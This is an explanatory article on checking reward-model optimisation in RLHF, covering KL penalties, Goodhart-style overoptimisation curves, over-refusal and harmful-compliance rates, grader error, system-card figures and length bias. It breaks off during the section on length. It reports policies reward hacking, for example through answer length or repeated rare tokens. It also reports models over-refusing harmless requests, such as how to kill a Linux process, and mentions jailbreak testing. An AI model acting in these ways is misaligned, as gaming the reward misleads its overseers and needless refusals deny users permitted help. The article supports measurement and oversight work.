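# Refusal rate, response length and human win rate as checks on reward-model optimisation

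## What a reward model measures and why its score can mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the copy saved before this stage is the reference model. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, still call RLHF the dominant recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant.

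A reward model's score is a stand-in for what people want, so researchers call it the proxy reward. It can keep rising after answers stop improving, and even as they get worse. Developers therefore track measures that don't come from the reward model: how often the model being trained refuses requests, how long its answers are, how well it does on tests with checkable answers, and how often people prefer its answers to another model's. Which problems these measures need to detect depends on how the score is produced.

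### From paired preferences to a score

The comparisons usually come from paid labellers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers broke every ranking down into pairs (nine answers give 36). To turn such pairs into a score, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden number r, and that the gap between two of these numbers fixes the odds of one answer beating the other:

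P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that a labeller will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred), averaged over the pairs. A pair ranked correctly by one point has a loss of 0.31, while a pair ranked wrongly by one point has a loss of 1.31, so misranked pairs influence the training most.

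The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score does not change its result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the reward scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. That zero point is a convention, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable.

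The score is also a rough prediction of what particular people prefer. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models trained on their choices predicted those labellers' preferences 72 per cent of the time, and those of labellers left out of the training data 70 per cent of the time. Even before optimisation begins, then, the score is wrong about a labeller's preference in more than one comparison in four. Some of these errors come from disagreement between people, which no reward model could remove.

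Umer and colleagues argue that a single score necessarily loses the trade-offs between helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style, and that training against it amplifies whichever of these it responds to most. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit also made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for human evaluators. That error is modest on a fixed set of summaries, but training a policy against the same score would repeatedly reward it for writing longer ones.

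### Training against the score: the KL penalty

With the reward model fixed, the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy's probabilities towards the answers that scored well. Developers typically subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts x and the policy's own answers y:

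r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (most papers write it β). The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the logarithm is 3.0, so at λ = 0.05 that answer loses 0.15 points of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes token-level implementations, which spread the penalty over the tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and add the reward model's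 score at the end.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Researchers choose the penalty's strength largely by trying different values. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used λ = 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models on the view that these are harder to overoptimise. *RLBFF* (2025) tried 0.01 and 0.05 and got better results with 0.01. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty around a mediocre reference model limits how good the policy can become, while a weak one leaves room to exploit errors in the reward.

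### Win rate

The most direct check on the score is to ask people to compare answers. A model's win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which people prefer its answer to a baseline's, with a tie counting as half a win. A win rate of 50 per cent means people prefer each model equally often. If a new model wins 104 of 200 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 76, its win rate is (104 + 10) / 200, or 57 per cent.

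A win rate cannot be interpreted without its baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but preferred the same model to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71 per cent of the time. Still, a win rate has a fixed meaning, unlike the reward model's score, and a fresh set of human comparisons does not inherit the reward model's errors.

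### Goodhart's law and the gold-model experiment

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to a later paper by Keith Hoskin. Applied to reward models, Goodhart's law predicts that true quality rises at first along with the proxy reward, then levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. The falling stretch is called overoptimisation. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy earns high proxy reward on new prompts too, because the problem is what the reward measures.

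Plotting precisely how true quality changes during optimisation requires measuring it at many points along many training runs, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, treating the answers it scored higher as better. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold-standard model.

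They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so that no weights change. The KL divergence then follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and R for the gold reward relative to the start, they fitted these curves:

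Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both curves, α describes the gain per unit of distance and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right very close to the start.

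Its peak is easy to find. The derivative of R is α − β log d − β, and this equals zero when log d = α/β − 1, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The gold reward at that point is β times the distance. The curve returns to zero where log d = α/β, and that is always e (about 2.72) times as far out as the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve runs like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward R |
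|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0.00 |

The top of the curve is broad, and the gold reward stays within about a sixth of its maximum between 25 and 225 nats. Stopping somewhat early or late therefore loses little reward, but the downturn is also hard to notice in noisy data. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to about 403, so a developer could not guess where the peak is from a previous run with a different reward model.

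In the experiments, the position of the peak depended mostly on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had smaller β, and so a later and gentler decline, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty halted the policy earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run would have done, without raising the gold reward attainable at a given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

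They explain the decline by distinguishing between kinds of Goodhart effect. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for favourable noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the score. With well-behaved noise, however, true quality never falls. They attribute most of the fall to answers drifting outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for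 single questions are erratic (the top choice from 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored highly), and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

Developers training a real assistant cannot see this curve. They can plot the proxy reward and the KL divergence, but they have no gold score, and anyone who had an accurate one would train on it. Developers therefore have to use other measures. Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human labellers in 2020, and a second reward model can supply part of the missing curve. The gold model was itself only a model of human labels, and Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

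### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

If the curve is invisible, a rule for how far to go would be valuable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from the number of preference comparisons, M, behind the proxy. Gao and colleagues had varied the size of the dataset without finding a clean law. The new result is that the attainable gain in true reward is at most roughly

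σ √( 2 min{K, log(pM)} )

where K is the KL budget, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The reasoning treats alignment as a selection problem in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For large N, the best of N draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and picking it uses about log N nats, so the gain grows with the square root of the budget K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about any others, so it can at best choose the best relevant answer among those compared. Once K reaches about log(pM), a larger budget brings no further gain even with an ideal proxy, and with an ordinary one it risks overoptimisation. The safe budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.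 Doubling that number would raise the budget by only 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by 500 would raise the budget by 6.2.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers used these to train proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward that each proxy could deliver followed √(log M) closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels) and clearly did not follow M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well with noiseless labels (R² of 0.990) and slightly better with noisy ones. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better in the tests.

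The evidence for diminishing returns looks solid, but it gives weaker support for a stopping rule. The published fits concern the height of the peak, while the claim about its position on the KL axis rests on the theory. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula gives a rate of growth but no starting value. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left trained policies and human raters to future work. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit in nats worked out for one does not carry over to the other.

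### Three failures and one number

True quality can decline in several ways, which developers need to distinguish because the remedies differ. Skill loss is worse performance on tasks with checkable answers than at an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Lambert notes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that repeated rounds of preference training can weaken mathematics and coding while improving chat. Style drift is a change in length, format, wording or tone that the task did not call for. His example is the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in April 2025, which reached second place with long, emoji-filled, relentlessly enthusiastic answers. The model Meta later released ranked far lower. Reward hacking means gaining reward through flaws in the reward itself, as when a policy keeps answering "Javascript" because repeated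 rare tokens score well. These categories overlap. For example, answers that grow longer because the reward model scores length too highly show both style drift and reward hacking.

The KL divergence registers all three in the same way as it registers improvement, because it adds up changes in probability whether or not they help anyone. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL divergence without changing either score, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely raising the KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to be negligible, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model, even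 under a KL penalty. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which is the safer case, but they expect that future sources of reward may not be.

A toy simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates the ambiguity of KL divergence. The reference model is a bell curve, and the policy moves 5 per cent of its probability to a cluster of outputs six standard deviations away, which the reference model almost never produces. When the rest of the policy has barely moved, the new cluster is obvious because it raises the KL divergence, in the direction that RLHF penalises, from 0.04 to 0.75. When the rest has made a harmless shift of two standard deviations, the cluster raises the divergence from 2.00 to 2.62. But a harmless shift of 2.29 standard deviations with no new cluster also gives 2.62.

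## Refusals: requests wrongly declined and wrongly answered

KL divergence may rise because a policy has started refusing ordinary questions or because it has learned to answer them better, and counting refusals helps to show which. In 2023, a common test of a chat model was to ask it how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert reproduces a reply in which the model declined to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Later that year, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave a similar answer about Python processes on a server.

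Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame such replies on "too much RLHF", as many people do. Developers set the balance between caution and usefulness in their data-collection guidelines, and the finished product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and often separate safety filters. Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat website strengthened Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. To isolate the effect of training, a developer therefore has to test the policy without filters and with the same system prompt at every checkpoint.

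### Two error rates

Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have answered, and harmful compliance is answering one that it should have declined. Measuring them requires a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming and a set of harmful ones. A single refusal rate across both sets can hide changes in each. For example, with 500 prompts in each set, an early checkpoint might refuse 20 of the harmless prompts and 470 of the harmful ones, while a later checkpoint refuses 50 and 440. The overall refusal rate would be 49 per cent both times, but over-refusal would have risen from 4 to 10 per cent and harmful compliance from 6 to 12 per cent.

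The overall refusal rate is an even less reliable check in live traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of the total. If the share of harmless requests refused rises from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent, the share of harmful requests answered can rise from 10 to almost 30 per cent while the overall refusal rate stays at 2.8 per cent.

Separate rates also help a developer interpret a change in the policy. If both error rates fall, the policy has become better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer, but if one falls and the other rises, it may only have become more or less willing to refuse anything that looks sensitive. Researchers call a change that improves one measure without worsening the other a Pareto improvement.

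### How reward optimisation moves refusals

Developers can teach refusals through the preference data. For a request that the model should decline, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies, as Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* described in 2024. If words such as "kill" appear mostly in prompts of this kind, a reward model can predict the labels fairly well from the words alone, and it will then give high scores to refusals of harmless prompts that contain them. As a result, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), stronger safety training raises the refusal rate on toxic prompts and, often disproportionately, on harmless prompts that resemble them.

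Researchers disagree about why models over-refuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reviews several groups that blame excessive attention to particular harmful words, and another that argues that the prompts are ambiguous and that a model cannot safely comply without more context. More training pairs in which "kill" is used harmlessly would help with the first problem, but a clarifying question may be the right response to the second.

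Small scoring errors can change the refusal rate a lot. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy's odds of refusing rather than answering are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(g/λ), where g is the reward model's score for refusing minus its score for answering. This assumes that all refusals of a prompt get the same score, and that all answers do too. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless prompt 2 per cent of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores refusing 0.1 points higher than answering. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means labellers would choose the refusal only 52.5 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, and the refusal rate rises to 13 per cent. Training usually stops short of this optimum, so the shift in a real run would be smaller.

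A reward model trained mainly on comparisons of helpfulness may also err in the other direction, scoring a detailed answer slightly above a curt refusal whatever the request. By the same arithmetic, a lead of 0.1 points for answering a harmful prompt would raise harmful compliance from 2 to 13 per cent.

Training a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts can also make it answer more harmful ones, so a developer who corrects over-refusal needs to track harmful compliance too. Interconnects suggests making the refusal the rejected answer for borderline prompts, such as the Python one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead changes the reward. On harmless prompts, it averages a helpfulness reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the response is a refusal. Because that verdict becomes part of the proxy reward, a different grader has to check the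 trained policy.

Few published curves show both errors over the course of an RLHF run. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) provides a near equivalent for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It analyses over-refusal at the checkpoint after each pass through the training data, and averages results for its trained models over five runs with different random seeds. Repeating runs is worth copying, because a single run cannot show whether a change between two checkpoints came from the training method or from chance. But supervised fine-tuning has no reward model to exploit, so its refusal curves may not resemble those of RLHF.

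### Building the prompt sets

The standard method of measuring false refusals goes back to XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), they identified overreaction to individual words as a main cause of false refusals. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 benign prompts that seem toxic, in 10 categories. SORRY-Bench, from 2024, tests whether models wrongly answer unsafe requests, using about 450 requests that cover some 45 kinds of harm.

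Labelling errors in a set of harmless prompts can inflate the measured over-refusal rate. If 2 per cent of the prompts are in fact harmful, a policy that behaves perfectly will show 2 per cent over-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a manually filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 safe prompts from XSTest, and fixed the exact version of each dataset so that later results would be comparable.

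*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and put each to six models. The classic over-refusal collections were close to saturated, meaning that models made too few errors on them to reveal much difference. Anthropic has responded with harder versions of its tests of harmful and harmless requests, which appear in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6.

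Newer benchmarks also test for over-refusal in settings that early ones left out. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input, and found that Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 48.8 per cent of its harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4 per cent. When the researchers added a written description of the background, the average over-refusal rate fell for every model, which suggests that missing context causes some of these errors. But more context can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more when the prompt invoked legal authority, and it cites a cybersecurity study in which stating that the user had authorisation had the same effect.

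The choice of prompts can exaggerate an improvement. Door-in-the-Face also uses newly written items that Claude Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts. An item that the model refuses 10 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance of passing that filter, so such a set will include some items that the model usually answers. Even an unchanged model would refuse fewer of the items when retested. A developer who builds a test from one checkpoint's failures and then scores the next checkpoint on it will therefore see some false progress.

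OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a more extreme case. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) using attacks that other models had developed against earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8 per cent of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra withstood 97.3 per cent. OpenAI notes that the older models' low scores are expected, given how the attacks were developed, and do not represent real traffic. It took half of the attacks from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, which guards against Astra having merely learned one attacker model's methods but does not remove the bias against the older models.

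Once the prompts are fixed, the policy should answer each one several times, because it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Door-in-the-Face drew four new answers to every refused prompt outside the harmful group. To track a training run, the prompts that the policy answered need repeats too. A prompt with a 20 per cent chance of refusal gets an answer on the first attempt four times in five, and without repeats its later refusals would go uncounted.

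With 250 prompts and one answer each, the 95 per cent margin around an over-refusal rate of 6 per cent is about three percentage points either way. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the part of that uncertainty that comes from the policy's randomness. The rest comes from the choice of prompts, and reducing it requires a larger prompt set. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint helps to keep uncertainty about prompt choice out of the comparison.

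### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Many responses are neither full answers nor refusals. A useful scheme has at least five labels: full answer, partial answer, safe alternative, clarifying question and refusal. Suppose that 1,000 harmless prompts produce 930 full answers, 25 partial answers, 15 safe alternatives, 10 clarifying questions and 20 refusals. The over-refusal rate is 2 per cent if only outright refusals count, and 7 per cent if everything short of a full answer does. Either definition can be reasonable, but a developer who changes it partway through a run will create a false trend. Developers who keep the five counts separate can recalculate the rate later, and can exclude refusals from average length and win rate, which refusals distort.

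Published schemes classify replies differently. OR-Bench sorts them into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts either kind of refusal as an error on harmless prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a five-point severity scale, from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Its second level combines replies that leave out key details with replies that decline the exact request but offer a useful safe alternative. On a harmful prompt, the safe alternative may be the best possible response, but a reply that leaves out key details may still be dangerous.

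For harmful prompts, a developer also has to grade the content of the policy's response, because a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. In its tests with repeated jailbreak attempts, OpenAI therefore scores whether a response could meaningfully help with the harmful request.

The simplest way to label refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't". This gives identical results every time, but it misses refusals worded differently and wrongly counts full answers that open with an apology. Each language also needs its own phrase list. OR-Bench's original detector worked only in English, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* built its French and German lists from what models actually wrote in those languages instead of translating the English list. The policy's wording also changes during reward optimisation. If it shifts from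 "I can't help with that" to "Let's look at something safer", a phrase matcher will count fewer refusals even though the policy declines just as often.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples, such as the open moderation model WildGuard, can recognise refusals that phrase lists miss. They are fast enough to run on every checkpoint, and their weights stay fixed, so the same response always gets the same label. Like reward models, they become less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from their training examples.

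Language-model graders can apply more detailed definitions, though much depends on their instructions. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* gives its GPT-5.1 grader the request, states that it is benign, and asks whether the model wrongly refused it. This keeps the grader's own caution from affecting the verdict, but it also means the grader will not catch a harmful prompt included in the harmless set by mistake. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* instructs its judge to look for direct refusals and gives two stock phrases as examples. A policy could pass this check with a polite reply that never addresses the request, although the helpfulness score in the same reward may discourage this.

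Whichever grader a developer chooses, its version and instructions should stay the same for the whole run. If the grader has to change, the developer can regrade saved responses from the old checkpoints.

### Correcting for grader error

A grader's mistakes matter most when refusals are rare. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the grader labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. If t is the true refusal rate, the grader will report

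observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The first term is the refusals it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for t gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, a rise in the observed over-refusal rate from 6 to 9 per cent means the true rate rose from 0.03/0.87 to 0.06/0.87, or from 3.4 to 6.9 per cent. The true rate doubled while the observed rate grew by only half, because false alarms added nearly the same amount to both observed rates.

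The change between the two corrected rates is more reliable than either rate. If the specificity is 0.96, the corrected rates become 2.3 and 5.8 per cent, each about a point lower, but the rise between them is still about 3.5 points. If an observed rate is below 1 − specificity, the corrected rate is negative, which means that the error from chance or a wrong estimate of specificity is larger than the true rate. Measuring an over-refusal rate of 0.1 per cent requires a grader with a specificity well above 99.9 per cent, or people to check every response that the grader flags.

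The correction fails if the grader's accuracy changes during training. Suppose the true rate doubles from 3.4 to 6.9 per cent, but the new refusals are so softly worded that the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The observed rate then rises only from 6.0 to 6.9 per cent. The old correction converts this to a rise from 3.4 to 4.5 per cent, which misses two thirds of the true increase. People therefore need to label a fresh sample of responses from several checkpoints. A random sample contains few refusals (about 17 in 500 at a true rate of 3.4 per cent), so it makes sense to oversample responses the grader flagged and weight the results to correct for this.

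Requiring two graders to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. The Door-in-the-Face paper counted a refusal only when two judges from different model families agreed. If each judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, and they erred independently, the pair would have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999. That trade-off is worthwhile when refusals are rare. Real judges tend to misjudge the same ambiguous responses, so the true gain in specificity is probably smaller.

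### Refusal figures in system cards

Developers now report both errors when they release a model, and the two error rates often move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reported that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent of harmful requests, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4, and reported refusals of benign requests separately. Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of harmful requests. In *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Zvi Mowshowitz called that test saturated and pointed to the refusal rate on benign requests, which rose from 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 to 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5.

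By contrast, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrongly declined fewer requests than Opus 4.6 but wrongly answered more. According to *Section 8* of a set of online notes on its system card, over-refusal fell from 0.71 to 0.06 per cent, while harmful responses roughly tripled, from 0.73 to 2.16 per cent. Almost all of the increase in harmful responses came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category that Anthropic had just added to the test, so scores from this card are not comparable with those from earlier cards.

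Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar pattern. The model rarely over-refused, and its harmless response rate was slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. When tested as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious ones least often. That looks more like a general shift towards answering than better judgement about which requests to answer. Anthropic had found the opposite shift in Claude Sonnet 5, which on similar tests refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reward optimisation, since successive models differ in many ways.

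OpenAI publishes a clearer view of the exchange for biology. It tested the models without their production safeguards on severe, dual-use and benign prompts. Converted into error rates, its results are:

| Model | Unsafe response, severe prompts | Unsafe response, dual-use prompts | Over-refusal, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
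| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

Over-refusal fell sharply from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe responses became somewhat more common. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, unsafe responses to severe prompts almost disappeared, but over-refusal doubled. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in all three columns, so it is better at distinguishing prompts it should refuse from those it should answer. OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 on its general safety chart, but the biology figures do not show one.

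SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on and found the same trade-off on a larger scale. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3 per cent of benign requests, down from 99 per cent. One way to combine the two rates is Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused plus the share of benign requests allowed, minus one. It is 0.78 for Astra and 0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

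J gives both errors equal weight, even though harmful and harmless requests are not equally common in real traffic. If 200 of every 10,000 biology requests were harmful and the test rates applied, Astra would stop about 33 more harmful requests than its predecessor and turn away about 360 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 33 requests could do, which refusal statistics don't measure.

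Error rates depend heavily on the prompts. RefusalBench, an online leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as refusing 33 per cent of its benign prompts, compared with 0.71 per cent on Anthropic's own set. The leaderboard also treats more refusals of dual-use requests as better, whereas Anthropic reports help with dual-use security tasks alongside help with benign ones. A developer has to decide which requests the policy should refuse before they can interpret either error rate.

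### Safe completions

OpenAI has made refusals harder to distinguish from answers. With GPT-5, in 2025, it introduced safe completions, a training approach that rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows, instead of teaching it to either comply fully or refuse. A model asked about a dangerous chemical might explain the hazards but not how to make it. OpenAI's main safety measure for GPT-6 Astra is therefore the safe completion rate, the share of responses whose content and actions its policies allow.

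The response about the chemical would count as safe by that measure. OR-Bench's scheme could label it an indirect refusal, and the five-point severity scale would probably put it at level two. SecureBio's test counts "soft" refusals, responses that don't substantively answer the prompt, so its label would depend on how much of the prompt the explanation answered. The same response could raise a model's safety score in one report and its refusal rate in another.

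A flat refusal also counts as a safe completion, so a policy can raise its safe completion rate by refusing more. OpenAI says GPT-6 Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks may partly reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests. It therefore plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and also looks for excessive or judgemental caveats. During training, a developer can make the same comparison at each checkpoint by recording how many safe responses to harmful prompts are outright refusals and how many offer something useful.

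## Response length and other measures of style

A policy that starts refusing more requests will usually write shorter answers on average, because most refusals are brief. Training against a helpfulness reward tends to make answers longer. Length is easy to record without a grader, and a sudden rise is often the first visible sign that training is exploiting something the reward model overvalues, although longer answers may also be better.

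### How much of the reward gain comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters in three settings. In WebGPT, human labellers chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the questions came from Stack Exchange's technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers in each comparison, with one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful. PPO training lengthened the answers in all three settings.

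| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain that survives within length bins | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

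To get the second row, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared each bin's average reward before and after training. They then averaged these changes, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose training raises the average score of short answers from 0.0 to 0.1 and that of long answers from 1.0 to 1.1. If the share of long answers also rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the overall average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14 per cent, comes from better scores at the same length.

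The 2 per cent figure for WebGPT is unreliable because answers grew so much during training that few length bins held answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15.1 per cent for WebGPT, 56.5 per cent for Stack and 19.1 per cent for RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

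For the last row of the table, they discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone, with a score that peaked at a target length L:

reward = 1 − | length/L − 1 |

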